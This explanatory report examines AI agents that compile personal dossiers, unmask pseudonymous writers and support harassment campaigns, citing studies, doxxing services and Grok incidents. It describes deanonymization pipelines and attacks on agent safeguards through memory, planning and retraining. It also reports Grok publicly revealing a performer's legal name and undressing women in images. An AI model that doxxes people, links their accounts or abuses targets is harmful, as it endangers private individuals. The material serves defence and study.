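The participants gave the dossiers an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. About 80% came across at least one surprising finding, and the median number of surprises was 11. The two press accounts describe these surprises slightly differently, 爱范儿 as findings that shocked people and Antipov as facts that they considered extremely hard to find. The participants had agreed to be investigated and knew that a report was coming.

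Of the volunteers, 27% thought the information could seriously hurt them or people close to them. This is much lower than the share who were surprised, which makes sense because many surprising facts are harmless. An old school prize, for example, is hard to find but would embarrass few people. The volunteers' answers must also depend on who they imagined reading the dossier, since a home address that doesn't interest most strangers is very dangerous if a violent former partner has it.

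The estimate of 30 hours is weaker evidence than the investigators' results, since most people have never investigated anyone and can only guess how long it takes. Some volunteers thought the question had no sensible answer, and 12% doubted that a specialist could have compiled such a detailed dossier. Still, the estimate fits the other figures fairly well. In the test with set questions, the agent matched about four hours of professional work for $16. At that rate, $100 buys about 25 hours.

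The researchers also asked what an AI assistant should do when someone requests a profile of a person. According to 爱范儿, 42% said it should usually refuse, 14% said it should usually help, and the other 44% took neither side. Refusal did not get a majority even though the respondents had just read what an agent could find out about them.

We can't easily tell whether the general public would be stricter. People who volunteer to be profiled are probably less protective of their privacy than average, though some may have joined because they were worried. About 50 of the people profiled did not complete the questionnaire, and we don't know whether they were bored, busy or upset. Chen and colleagues studied 2,159 comments on a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled information on students. Most of the relevant comments expressed concern, and many of the writers felt helpless.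 These commenters have the opposite bias to the volunteers, because people who are untroubled by such a post tend not to comment on it.

Consent also limits what we can learn from the study about victims. The volunteers didn't hide from the agent, with one exception described below, but some people at risk of stalking have spent years removing traces of themselves, so an agent would presumably find less about them. The researchers have not released the agent's implementation because of the risk of misuse. They want AI companies to test new models for this kind of abuse before release, as they already do for cyberattacks.

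### Errors in a mostly accurate report

Nearly 97% of the volunteers who rated their dossiers found at least one error. Antipov adds that in a detailed check of 20 volunteers' dossiers, about 3% of the claims were judged false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted.

The 97% and the 3% sound contradictory, but they are compatible. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, then the chance that a report of *n* claims contains no error at all is

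0.97ⁿ

About 97% of reports with 115 claims would contain at least one error, and a text of 12,800 words probably contains well over 115 claims. A system whose claims are nearly all correct can therefore still produce an error about nearly every person it profiles.

Some of the errors were comical, such as when the agent mistook a family cat with its own Facebook account for a volunteer's sister. More seriously, one dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could destroy a person's career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false claims the study assessed could have caused significant harm.

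If an agent wrote 10,000 dossiers with 115 claims each and made errors at the same rates, it would produce about 34,500 false claims, of which nearly 4,500 could do significant damage. These figures are rough because the number of claims per dossier is a guess, and the share of false claims that are damaging may not be 13% for other groups. Even so, any count of what such a project discovers should also include its false accusations.

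A false claim does more damage in a dossier like this than it would alone. Most people would doubt an anonymous post accusing Tom Reed of faking his nursing qualification. But if the same accusation appears on page 20 of a report that correctly names his ward, his street and both of his sisters, a reader who knows him a little will recognise several details and reasonably conclude that whoever wrote it researched him carefully.

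Checking a sample doesn't help much either. If a cautious reader verifies ten claims picked at random, and the error rate is 3%, there is a 74% chance that all ten are true (0.97¹⁰). After most such checks, the reader would be more confident in the claim about the qualification.

Reed could spot the error immediately because he remembers his own life. The volunteers found so many errors for the same reason, so we can't tell from their ratings how well anyone else would spot them. An employer or a hostile stranger has no such memory to check the report against. If Reed denies the accusation publicly, people will ask about the rest of the dossier, and he will have to confirm much of it or look evasive.

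Errors can also hurt people who aren't the target. If the agent confuses two men called Tom Reed and someone posts the result, people who come to harass one of them may go to the other's house. A dossier that mixes true and false details can both doxx and defame its target, and whoever posts it may not know which details are true.

### What a target can do

The obvious first step is to ask websites to remove the information. These requests usually go to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details, and some firms send them on their customers' behalf. One of these firms, Kanary, has sent over five million since 2020. Its *Poisoning the Well* reports that refusals are becoming more common, even for people whose lives depend on keeping their address private. Some data collectors now classify themselves as identity-verification or fraud-detection businesses, which lets them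 avoid newer privacy rules. Kanary has an interest in making the situation sound bad because it sells protection against it, but it would be unlikely to advertise that its main service is getting harder to deliver if the claim had no basis.

爱范儿 suggests deleting unused accounts and tightening privacy settings. This is free, and it removes material that an agent would otherwise read. Reed might remove an old profile with his phone number on it, but that would not affect the hospital's newsletter, the running club's results or his sister's photo.

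Chen and colleagues consider the other publishers the harder problem. Universities, employers and community groups post information to advertise or keep a record, so they may want to keep it online, and they often don't see it as private. A target can't easily make all of them delete it. Deletion may also come too late, as the researchers found cases where systems built on language models still showed compiled profiles, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone. They reported the problems they found to the platforms. Some did not reply, two asked for details, and only one indicated that it meant to address the issue.

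One proposal is for publishers to make records harder to link to each other and to remove hidden data, such as the time and place stored in a photo file. This seems more promising than asking each target to be careful, because one employer can protect thousands of people by changing how it publishes a newsletter. But the employer would be paying for a change that benefits others.

They also suggest that people audit themselves, and present IcebergExplorer as a tool for this. Someone who sees what an agent can find will at least know which page to worry about. But an audit requires the same search as an attack. If assistants refused every request for a profile, as 42% of the volunteers would usually prefer, they would also refuse people who want to know what a stalker could learn about them.

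Targets can also try to confuse the agent by planting text on their own pages, a use of prompt injection that Chen and colleagues tested as a defence against automated profiling. I don't expect this to help much in the long run, because it works only while agents are vulnerable to such text, and developers are working, for good reasons, to make agents ignore it.

Decoys, false facts planted among the true ones, don't depend on that weakness. Kanary has begun experimenting with them, and Paleka and colleagues tried them on one volunteer. 爱范儿 describes the planted facts, which were all reversible and unlikely to attract attention. They included thanks to a nonexistent girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, a false birth year and home town on a social media profile, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn.

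The agent compared the sources and wrote in the dossier that the target was engaged in deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only one decoy, the invented girlfriend, had any effect. It made the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking, or about $5 for a dossier that costs $100. If every decoy worked as well, it would take 20 to double the cost.

A test on one volunteer is not enough to rule out the method. Bolder lies, or lies planted consistently over several years, might work better, and a cheaper agent might not check them. But bolder lies would also do more to mislead employers, old friends and anyone else with an honest reason to look. The mild decoys had a drawback too, since anyone who read the finished dossier would learn that the volunteer had been trying to hide something.

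## Unmasking pseudonymous accounts

Deanonymization starts from text by an unknown author, rather than from a name as a dossier does, and links it to a real name or to another account that belongs to the same person. Suppose Tom Reed, the invented nurse in Leeds, also writes on a forum under a pseudonym. He complains about his ward, gives advice on marathon training and once asked how to tell his family that he was ill. If someone linked the account to him, strangers could learn all of this about him.

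The search can also run the other way, with a stalker who knows Reed trying to find the account where he speaks freely. Someone else may want to connect two pseudonymous accounts without learning a name. In each case, the attacker has one profile and must find the same person among many others, or conclude that the person isn't there.

Several weak clues can together identify the person behind a pseudonymous account. In a city of 800,000 people, perhaps one in 200 is a nurse and one in 1,000 runs marathons in under three hours. If the two traits are unrelated, only about four people have both. Lermen and colleagues cite an older finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that a zip code, a birth date and a gender can single out 87% of the US population.

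### The Netflix Prize attack

Netflix once released its customers' film ratings, without their names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could match some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method compared films, scores and dates, and gave more weight to films that few people had rated. In the version that Lermen and colleagues later used as a baseline, the weight of a film is

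w = 1 / ln(1 + c)

where c is the number of people who rated it. A film with 10 ratings gets a weight of 0.42 and one with 10,000 ratings gets 0.11, so a shared taste for an obscure documentary counts almost four times as much as a shared blockbuster. The original attack tolerated small differences in scores and dates, and it named a match only if the best record stood out clearly from the rest.

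The method needs both sources to be tables with the same columns. Forum posts aren't organized that way, so someone would have to read them all and fill in the table by hand. Few attackers would do that except for a very valuable target.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether agents could repeat the attack without its hand-built rules. They drew 1,000 users from the Netflix data and made a noisy fragment of each user's history, with about half the scores off by one star and the dates off by up to 21 days. The agent received a fragment and plain instructions to find the matching record. With eight films in the fragment, the old method succeeded about 98% of the time, which left little room for improvement. With only two films, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 79.2% of the users. The old method found 56.0%, or 60.2% when it allowed larger differences in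 dates.

Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored only 53.3% with two films, and its results varied widely between samples. Agents are therefore not always better than a good formula when the data is already in a table. Their larger advantage is that they can also work with data that hasn't been put in a table.

### An agent that starts from one profile

Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. This let the researchers check the results without unmasking anyone who was trying to stay anonymous. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing details that would lead straight to the owner, such as personal websites, usernames and the names of their own projects. It kept employers, universities, cities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. An agent with web search then tried to identify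 each user.

The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Its recall, the share of findable people it named correctly, was 67% (226 of 338). Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90% (226 of 251). An attacker can usually trade one for the other, because an agent that answers only when it is nearly certain makes fewer mistakes but also finds fewer people.

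The results on Reddit depended on what people wrote about. Among 25 academics, the agent named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for advice about software careers, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Lermen and colleagues think the second group was harder to identify because, for many of them, only generic remarks about software engineering remained after the direct identifiers were removed.

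### Matching two databases

When an agent relies on a search engine, it is hard to tell how much the model contributes. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second method that compares two fixed sets of profiles. In one test, the attacker has the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and looks for their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The attacker already knows each person's name, as a stalker would.

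The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads each person's posts and extracts clues to identity, such as a profession, a city or a long-standing hobby.
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "works nights on a ward" lands close to "hospital nurse" although the two share no words. The software keeps the 100 candidates closest to the target.
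3. A cheap model picks the most likely candidate from these 100, or none. A more capable model then checks that one pair in detail.
4. The second model states how confident it is, and the attack gives no answer below a chosen level.

The researchers also ran two tests on Reddit. In the first, they split film fans' activity between a large general forum and five smaller ones. In the second, they split people's histories into two periods a year apart and tried to rejoin them. The table gives the recall in each test. The old method is an adaptation of the Netflix Prize attack.

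| Test | People to match | Candidates | Old method, 99% precision | Language models, 99% precision | Language models, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LinkedIn to Hacker News** | 987 | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| **Film fans on Reddit** | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| **Reddit histories split in time** | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

The best result was 68% recall at 90% precision, from the LinkedIn attack on a pool of 1,000 candidates. Recall fell only to about 55% with 89,000 candidates, and the researchers extrapolate that it would be 45% with a million.

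At 99% precision, the LinkedIn attack correctly identifies about 445 people and misidentifies four or five. An attacker who accepts 90% precision gets about 90 more correct names and 55 more wrong ones, so only about 62% of the extra guesses are right.

The film test was hardest because the method could use only opinions about films, and nearly half the people had mentioned just one film in both places. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for those people and 48.1% for people with ten or more films in common. The more someone writes, the easier they are to match, even on a harmless subject like horror films.

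In the test with split histories, the researchers replaced the stated confidence with a tournament, in which a model ranked all the proposed matches by repeatedly comparing two and choosing the more plausible one. This nearly doubled recall at 99% precision, from 20.3% to 38.4%. The tournament works only with a large batch of accounts, so it is useful for unmasking thousands of people but not a single target.

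### Interviews with no answer key

Anthropic removed identifying details from 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, then published them. Lermen and colleagues tried their agent on 33 of the scientists interviewed and judged that it had identified nine. They could not be sure, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews. Their agent first linked 72 of them to a named individual. They repeated each of these searches up to four times and kept a match only if at least three runs produced the same person, at least two of them with high confidence. Thirty matches failed this test. A second method searched only for published work that fitted the interview, without stating that the aim was to identify anyone, and added one match. The total was 43 verified matches, or 3.4% of the interviews.

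Repetition removes lucky guesses but not errors that the agent makes every time, so a "verified" answer is stable but not necessarily correct. Wen and Li therefore built 822 synthetic interviews with known answers. They chose real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and collected facts from pages that those people had linked to. A language model then wrote an interview in which each person talks about AI at work. The researchers removed any direct identifiers they found. Human judges who were shown a mixture of real and synthetic interviews told them apart 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

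The five best of 15 setups identified the right person in 47% to 48% of the synthetic interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models. These rates are far above 3.4% because the people in the synthetic set were easier to identify. All of them had a public presence, and more than half were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors. The model that wrote the interviews also had instructions to include as many facts about them as it naturally could. The synthetic set is useful for comparing models and defences, but it is weak evidence of how many ordinary interviewees an agent could find.

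The difficulty was finding a search result that named the person. Even the best setup found one for only 53.3% of the interviews, but once one appeared, the models got the answer right 91.2% of the time. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest. A professor's employer, field and publications together point to one person, whereas a whole cast shares a film credit.

With web search turned off, three open-weight models still identified between 15% and 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

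### What a writing style gives away

The methods described so far rely mainly on the content of people's writing. Stylometry, an older field, studies writing style through features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. Zhang and Zhang (2026) combined the two approaches in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*. Their software measured stylistic features in news articles and gave the measurements to GPT-4.1, which judged whether two texts had the same author.

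In the easier test, the attacker suspects one journalist and wants to know which articles that person wrote. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is high only if both of its components are high. The system scored 0.674 with 10 known articles by the suspect and 0.827 with 500, although the benefit levelled off at around 300. Comparing embeddings alone scored 0.500. Stylometry therefore works best against people who have already published a lot under their own names.

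In the harder test, the attacker started without a suspect. With a prepared database of authors and their articles, the system's first guess was right 7.8% of the time, and its top three guesses included the true author 15.6% of the time. Without the database it never succeeded, mainly because its web search rarely added the true author to the list of suspects.

This suggests that an unknown author is fairly safe from someone who has no idea where to look. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and this is less true of newer models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing to compare. The main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews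 nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One researcher, who had helped run the conference, carried out this test alone so that the others never saw the reviews.

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, it reached 76% when the researchers gave it the conference's public list of reviewers.

The model can't have memorised who wrote these reviews, but it had probably read other work by the same people. The researchers asked it to rate how well it knew each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of recent comments. It named 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year and 2% for people with none.

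A username isn't a real name, but this result still matters to people who open a second account to ask an embarrassing question. A model that can recognise writing from their regular account might link the question to it. The study did not test this directly, since the comments it used came from people's usual accounts, and someone who is trying to hide may write differently.

When a model identifies an author, it is hard to separate the role of writing style from that of subject. In a small test on 34 research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 could name one of the authors for 12% of the papers from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Knowing who works on a topic clearly helps, and the rest of the text helps further.

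### Links that nobody requested

A person's search history can identify them even if they have never written for an audience. In 2006, AOL released a large collection of search histories with users' names replaced by numbers. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had searched for themselves, then picked 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access made 10 identifications that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers chose promising cases from about 1.6 million, so the result doesn't estimate how many AOL users could be identified. But the consequences for those 10 people could be serious, since a search history may reveal illnesses, debts and family crises.

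The researchers also tested whether an agent would identify someone during ordinary work. They gave it two small tables, one anonymous and one with customer records, and asked an innocent question, such as whether people who write more reviews also spend more. Only one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 pointed out that person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of clue, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. The tables had only 10 rows each, so a match was much easier to notice than it would be in a real company's files.

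Adding a privacy instruction reduced Claude's average on these innocent requests from 77% to 7%, while its success at the task fell only from 97% to 92%. The instruction protects against accidental linking but not against an attacker, who would leave it out.

### When most accounts have no match

In the main matching tests, every person had a matching account. Outside a test, an attacker usually doesn't know whether a match exists. Many forum users have no LinkedIn page, and most people on LinkedIn have never posted on Hacker News.

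Suppose an attacker tries to match 1,000 accounts that all have a match, with 68% recall at 90% precision. The attacker names 680 people correctly. These are 90% of about 756 answers, so the other 76 are wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 accounts have a match and wrong guesses stay as frequent, the attacker names 68 people correctly and still names 76 wrong people.

| Accounts with a match, out of 1,000 | Right | Wrong | Precision |
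|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 680 | 76 | 90% |
| **100** | 68 | 76 | 47% |
| **10** | 7 | 76 | 8% |

Lermen and colleagues give the general formula:

Precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + π · FMR + (1 − π) · FPIR)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, and TPR is the recall. FMR is how often the attack names the wrong person when an account has a match, and FPIR is how often it names anyone when an account has no match. The table uses 0.68 for TPR and 0.076 for both error rates. All three rows apply the same attack to different sets of accounts.

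In the second row, more than half of the people named have nothing to do with the account. The method picks whoever most resembles the author, so if the author is a nurse in Leeds who runs marathons, a person it wrongly names is likely to be another marathon-running nurse in Leeds.

The wrong person then has to answer for whatever the account posted, such as an insult to a colleague or a confession of an affair. If the account were Reed's, he could prove it by logging in, but he has no similar way to prove that it isn't. The platform may have records that would clear him, but using them would reveal something about another user, and the real author has good reason to stay silent.

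Models don't reliably refrain from naming someone when they haven't identified the right person. Wen and Li examined interviews where the correct name appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 81.6% of these interviews, the model named a specific wrong person.

An attacker can require more certainty before accepting a name. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their attack could keep 90% precision and still identify 9% of the people with a match, even if only one account in 10,000 had one. Among a million such accounts, 100 would have a match and the attack would find nine of them, so 90% precision would allow only one wrong name. The evidence that the attack could be this accurate is thin, because the researchers tested it on only 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if it made no mistakes on those, it could still produce several hundred wrong names per million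 accounts.

Someone who wants to harass people may not care whether a name is correct, because checking it takes effort and a mistake harms somebody else.

### Were the test accounts too easy?

The 338 Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they weren't trying to hide. The researchers removed the obvious identifiers afterwards, but people who expect to be anonymous probably mention their employer and city less often. A reader made this objection when Lermen and colleagues summarised the study online, and pointed out that it also applies to the split accounts, because someone who writes under one username for years has no reason to make their later posts look different from their earlier ones.

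The researchers accept much of this. They say that recall may be lower for real pseudonymous accounts than in their test, but that the rate of wrong guesses should be about the same, because a well-calibrated attack should give no answer when an account contains too few clues.

This is a reasonable defence of the error rate, but not of the precision. If recall fell by half in the example above, the attack would name 340 people correctly and still name 76 wrongly, so precision would drop from 90% to 82%. When accounts are harder to identify, the attack names fewer of their owners, but each name it gives is less likely to be right.

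Better evidence comes from people who really were anonymous. Wen and Li found stable matches for 3.4% of the interviews, whereas Desai and colleagues identified who wrote 55% of the conference reviews. The second study used a much stronger model, but its subjects were also different. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference publish often in the field they are reviewing, while most of the interviewees were ordinary workers. The objection probably holds for people who have written little in public, but mostly fails for those who have written a lot.

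As with the dossiers, these tests left out people with a strong reason to hide, such as whistleblowers, for whom a single mistake can do far more harm.

### What platforms can restrict

Lermen and colleagues think the most effective short-term step for platforms is to limit access to user data. They suggest capping how much anyone can download through a site's API, detecting automated scraping and restricting bulk exports. They expect model refusals and monitoring by AI companies to help only to a limited extent.

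Limits on bulk access would be most effective against the method that matches two databases, because it needs thousands of candidate profiles to compare. They would do little to stop an agent that starts from one person's posts and searches the web. A platform can't do much to protect a user who has been singled out in this way, short of hiding that user's posts from the public.

Stricter limits on access would mainly protect what people write from now on. The Reddit comments in the study came from archives that anyone could already download, and a platform can't recall those copies. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts doesn't remove them from a model that has already learned from them. Stricter limits would also get in the way of researchers, including those who study harassment, so a platform would need some way to give them access.

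### What to do before releasing a dataset

People usually remove names before publishing interviews or chat logs. Wen and Li compared this precaution with other defences on 143 of their synthetic interviews. In each interview, at least one model had previously identified the person. The table shows the average identification rate across 12 setups with each defence.

| Change to the interview | Identified |
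|---|---|
| **None** | 75.1% |
| **Names, places and similar details masked** | 62.0% |
| **Masked and then paraphrased** | 45.9% |
| **Revealing passages removed** | 35.1% |
| **True details replaced with false ones** | 34.2% |

Masking did little because most of the identifying information is in ordinary phrases. "I ran the night ward for six years before I moved into training" contains no name, but it may fit only one person in a city. The averages also overstate how well masking works, since an attacker can try several models. At least one of the 12 setups still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews.

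Wen and Li trained a small model to find the revealing passages, using records of earlier attacks that included what the attacking models had searched for. Removing the passages it marked changed only 2.6% of the text and protected identities nearly as well as false details did. Removal seems more useful for research data, because readers can see that something is missing, whereas false details would mislead them. Some of the stronger models also treated the false details as transcription errors and still named the right person. A false detail that works may point the attacker to somebody else.

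Rewriting a text helps to hide its author's style, but a rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps the author's subject and opinions. Zhang and Zhang had their agent list the features that gave an author away and then rewrite the article to remove them. This lowered the score for a suspected journalist from 0.827 to 0.561, while a simple paraphrase lowered it to 0.762. Desai and colleagues tested a paraphrase meant to disguise the author's style. On a set of private reviews, it cut the success rate of two strong models from about 41% to 15%, but on Reddit comments it only cut Opus 5.5's success rate from 16.8% to 10.4%.

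Before releasing a dataset, its owner could also run an agent on it to see whom the agent finds, as Lermen and colleagues recommend. This takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent, but a dataset that passes may not stay safe for long because newer models can identify more. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and identified nearly twice as many Reddit comments. The owner can't withdraw the data once others have copied it.

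The alternative is to keep the data and control who uses it. Wen and Li have not released their synthetic interviews, because each is based on a real person. They are designing a service that would let other researchers run tests on the interviews under supervision. Such a service takes money and staff to maintain, but its owner could tighten the rules when a stronger model appears.

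## People who direct agents against a target

A dossier does harm only when somebody uses it, and often that will be the person who ordered it, because they already had a grudge. An agent with write access can do much of the harassment that follows, although in the known cases people still did most of it themselves.

### The work in a campaign

Suppose a former colleague wants to drive Tom Reed, the invented nurse, out of his job. Working alone, she has to decide what to accuse him of and write it in enough different ways that it doesn't look like one person's grudge. She also has to get several accounts to post from, answer the people who defend him, and keep going for weeks.

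A language model can do nearly all of the writing. Given a dossier, it can pick out the facts most likely to hurt and write 40 versions of one accusation with no sentence in common, which would get past the simple rules that stop a script. An agent can also read Reed's reply and answer it within a minute, at any hour, and it can be scheduled to resume the next day.

Accounts are harder to get, because platforms often ask new users to verify themselves, for example with a phone number, and close accounts that behave like spam. The colleague would have to supply the accounts and replace the ones she lost. The trade in stolen accounts seems to be growing. Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* reports a fourfold increase in such activity from 2025 to 2026 in the channels it identified. The company sells monitoring of fringe platforms to security teams.

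The colleague also has to choose Reed, pay for the agent and restart it when it breaks. Scheduled jobs often failed in the tests by Shapira and colleagues. An agent can't follow Reed home or make strangers care about him, though it can write the post that sets them off. A campaign hurts most when real people join in, ring the hospital and turn up at his door.

An agent may make the biggest difference to how long a campaign lasts. Someone who writes the fortieth message herself has to read Reed's pleas first, and may get bored, ashamed or frightened of being caught. If the agent reads the replies, she may never see them. Nobody seems to have measured this, but it would fit how people behave when they can delegate an unpleasant job.

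### The doxxing services on Soyjak Party

The clearest case of people building AI tools to target others comes from Soyjak Party, an imageboard where people post pictures and text without registering a name. Its users organise harassment campaigns, which they call "raids", mostly against private individuals. They often pick members of minorities, activists and people who make online content, according to Antipov, who covered Open Measures' investigation of the site. The investigators found discussions of at least three AI doxxing services that had appeared since October 2025.

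The developers all connected existing language models to search tools and to personal data from old security breaches, rather than training a model from scratch. A user enters a name or some other starting point, and the service searches for information that identifies the person and compiles what it finds.

The developer of the first service shared it with other forum members and asked them to report bugs and suggest improvements. The members tried it on real targets, who did not know about the testing, and the developer gradually added the features the members wanted.

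In March 2026, another service appeared. Its author advertised it on an anonymous forum as a fully autonomous doxxing agent that could prepare a complete dossier from one request, with almost no help from the user. Claims in such advertisements deserve some suspicion, but this one is plausible because Paleka and colleagues built an agent that does roughly this for a named person.

Even if the claim was true, only the research was autonomous. A person still had to choose the target and decide what to do with the resulting report. Open Measures found reports on at least four private individuals on the imageboard, where forum members had presumably posted them. In a community that already organises raids, posting a report may be all an attacker needs to do, because other members are willing to harass the target without being paid.

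These services are also harder to defend against than an agent that reads only the open web, because they use breached data. A target can ask a website to take down a page, but Open Measures points out that removal services can't reach data that has already leaked. Although this data is often old or incomplete, the investigators saw forum users combine outdated fragments to identify and attack new targets.

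Some of the best evidence that the tools were unreliable comes from their users. Forum members warned each other that the models could mix up different people or invent details, and they had little reason to exaggerate because they had no wish to protect anyone. Nobody on the forum was going to ask a target which parts of a report were wrong, and Antipov notes that a false report can start a campaign against an uninvolved person.

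How far the services have spread is less certain. The investigators found mentions of them on another forum, Kiwi Farms, and in a Discord channel, and Antipov concludes that the technology has already left Soyjak Party. Open Measures' own summary from September is more cautious, describing the tools as starting to spread but AI doxxing as still "largely limited" to Soyjak Party. The cautious version is probably closer to the truth, because Open Measures sells early warnings and has no commercial reason to play the threat down, and because people mention many tools they never use.

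There are only four reports, and members of this forum doxxed people by hand long before they had agents. The services matter because they allow members who lack the skill or patience for the research to doxx people too. The investigators withheld the services' names and addresses to avoid attracting more such users.

### Grok's public replies

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on X (formerly Twitter). Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post and ask it something, and Grok posts its answer publicly in the same thread. Most chatbots show an answer only to the person who asked, who can then choose whether to share it.

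In February 2026, somebody posted a clip of an adult performer without identifying her. Another user tagged Grok and asked for her name. According to 404 Media's podcast episode *Ring Is Just Getting Started* (2026), Grok replied with her stage name, date of birth and legal name. She had kept her legal name private for more than ten years, partly to protect her family, and had used services that remove personal details from the web. 404 Media could not establish where Grok got her legal name.

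The user had only asked a question that most people would take as a request for her stage name. Grok, X's own chatbot, supplied her legal name and published it in a single step, although X prohibits doxxing. People then opened fake accounts in her name and posted her legal name on sites that share stolen videos. They also asked Grok what car she drove and where she lived.

In December 2025, Futurism tested the free web version of Grok with the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, reports that Grok returned correct and current home addresses for at least ten of them, with very little resistance. The sample is small, so even if Futurism had picked the names at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in six to nearly one in two. Cluley (2025), in *Privacy concerns raised*, reports that Grok also gave detailed instructions for stalking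 and surveillance.

Posting such an answer on X can itself be doxxing because it is public, whereas on the website only the user sees it and still has to act on it. According to a Futurism article excerpted in Briefly's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Grok had earlier appeared to give a well-known businessman's home address when strangers on X asked for it.

People used Grok's image tools for harassment in the same way. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* describes users who replied to photos of women by telling Grok to undress them. Grok usually answered in the thread with a picture of the woman in lingerie or a bikini. In the first week of 2026, it produced semi-nude images of women and girls on a much larger scale. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) calls this the continuation of years of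 abuse on the platform.

The person wrote only a single line of text. Grok made the picture and posted it beneath the woman's own photo, where she and her followers were likely to see it. Using ordinary editing software would have taken some skill, and the person would have had to post the result from their own account.

Gizmodo found that Grok occasionally replied with a link to a separate chat that contained the image. Anyone could follow the link, so this still exposed the woman, but it suggests that xAI could send answers about real people somewhere other than the public thread. A determined harasser could still copy a private answer, but it would have spared the performer a public disclosure that the person asking may not even have wanted.

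### A profiling service, a prosecution and a state campaign

Some services sell research about a person but don't publish it. In 2025, 404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* reported on a website advertised as able to find every comment a person had left on YouTube. A modified model from the French company Mistral then wrote a background report, with guesses about where the commenter lived, which languages they spoke and what their politics were. The service cost about $20 a month. The developer said it was for the police, but anyone with a credit card and an email address could sign up.

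The service had grown out of a site for looking up players of the video game League of Legends. The software collected the comments and the model drew conclusions from them, while the customer chose whom to investigate and what to do with the results.

Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes an American cyberstalking prosecution in which, according to an affidavit, the accused used Grok to make sexual material of the victim. Grok allegedly made only the material, while a person did the stalking, which Court Watch calls extreme and says caused harm offline. The case is more informative about evidence than about agents, because the FBI was able to obtain the accused's prompts.

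Large campaigns can already have plenty of human labour. OpenAI has described a Chinese operation against critics of the Communist Party that involved hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts on several platforms. One participant used ChatGPT to keep track of the work, and described forging American county court documents to get a dissident's account removed. Agents would save such an organisation money, but they would add more to what a lone stalker can do, because a stalker can't otherwise post from many accounts for months.

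### Tests of abuse over many turns

Many safety tests make a single harmful request and record whether the model refuses. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark that Davies presents for the UK's AI Security Institute, gives agents 110 longer malicious tasks in 11 categories, including harassment. A harassment campaign also depends on what the model does after the target replies.

Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, tested this by having one agent play a harasser and another play the victim in conversations of up to ten turns. The opening message came from a set of artificial dialogues based on real abusive posts. Another model then labelled each turn as one of eight kinds of harassment or as a refusal. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

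The harasser had a role and a goal in every setting, and nothing more in the first. In the others, the researchers also attacked the model's safeguards through its memory, its planning (in two versions) or its training. The table shows the attack success rate, roughly the share of conversations in which the agent became abusive, and the refusal rate.

| Setting | Gemini, abusive | Gemini, refusals | Llama, abusive | Llama, refusals |
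|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Role and goal only** | 39% | 25% | 64% | 11% |
| **Attack on memory** | 99.6% | 8% | 64% | 11% |
| **Attack on planning** | 81% and 98% | 26% and 17% | 57% and 61% | 13% and 11% |
| **Retrained on abuse** | 99% | 5% | 97% | 1% |

Padhi and colleagues conclude that closed models such as Gemini can be more vulnerable than open ones, but their data show this only after an attack. When given just a role and a goal, Gemini became abusive less often than Llama and took longer to do so, an average of 3.7 turns against Llama's 1.4. The paper's abstract obscures this difference by comparing 99.33% for retrained Gemini with 98.46% "without tuning", a figure from a version whose planning the researchers had already attacked. The comparable figure for Gemini without any attack is 39%.

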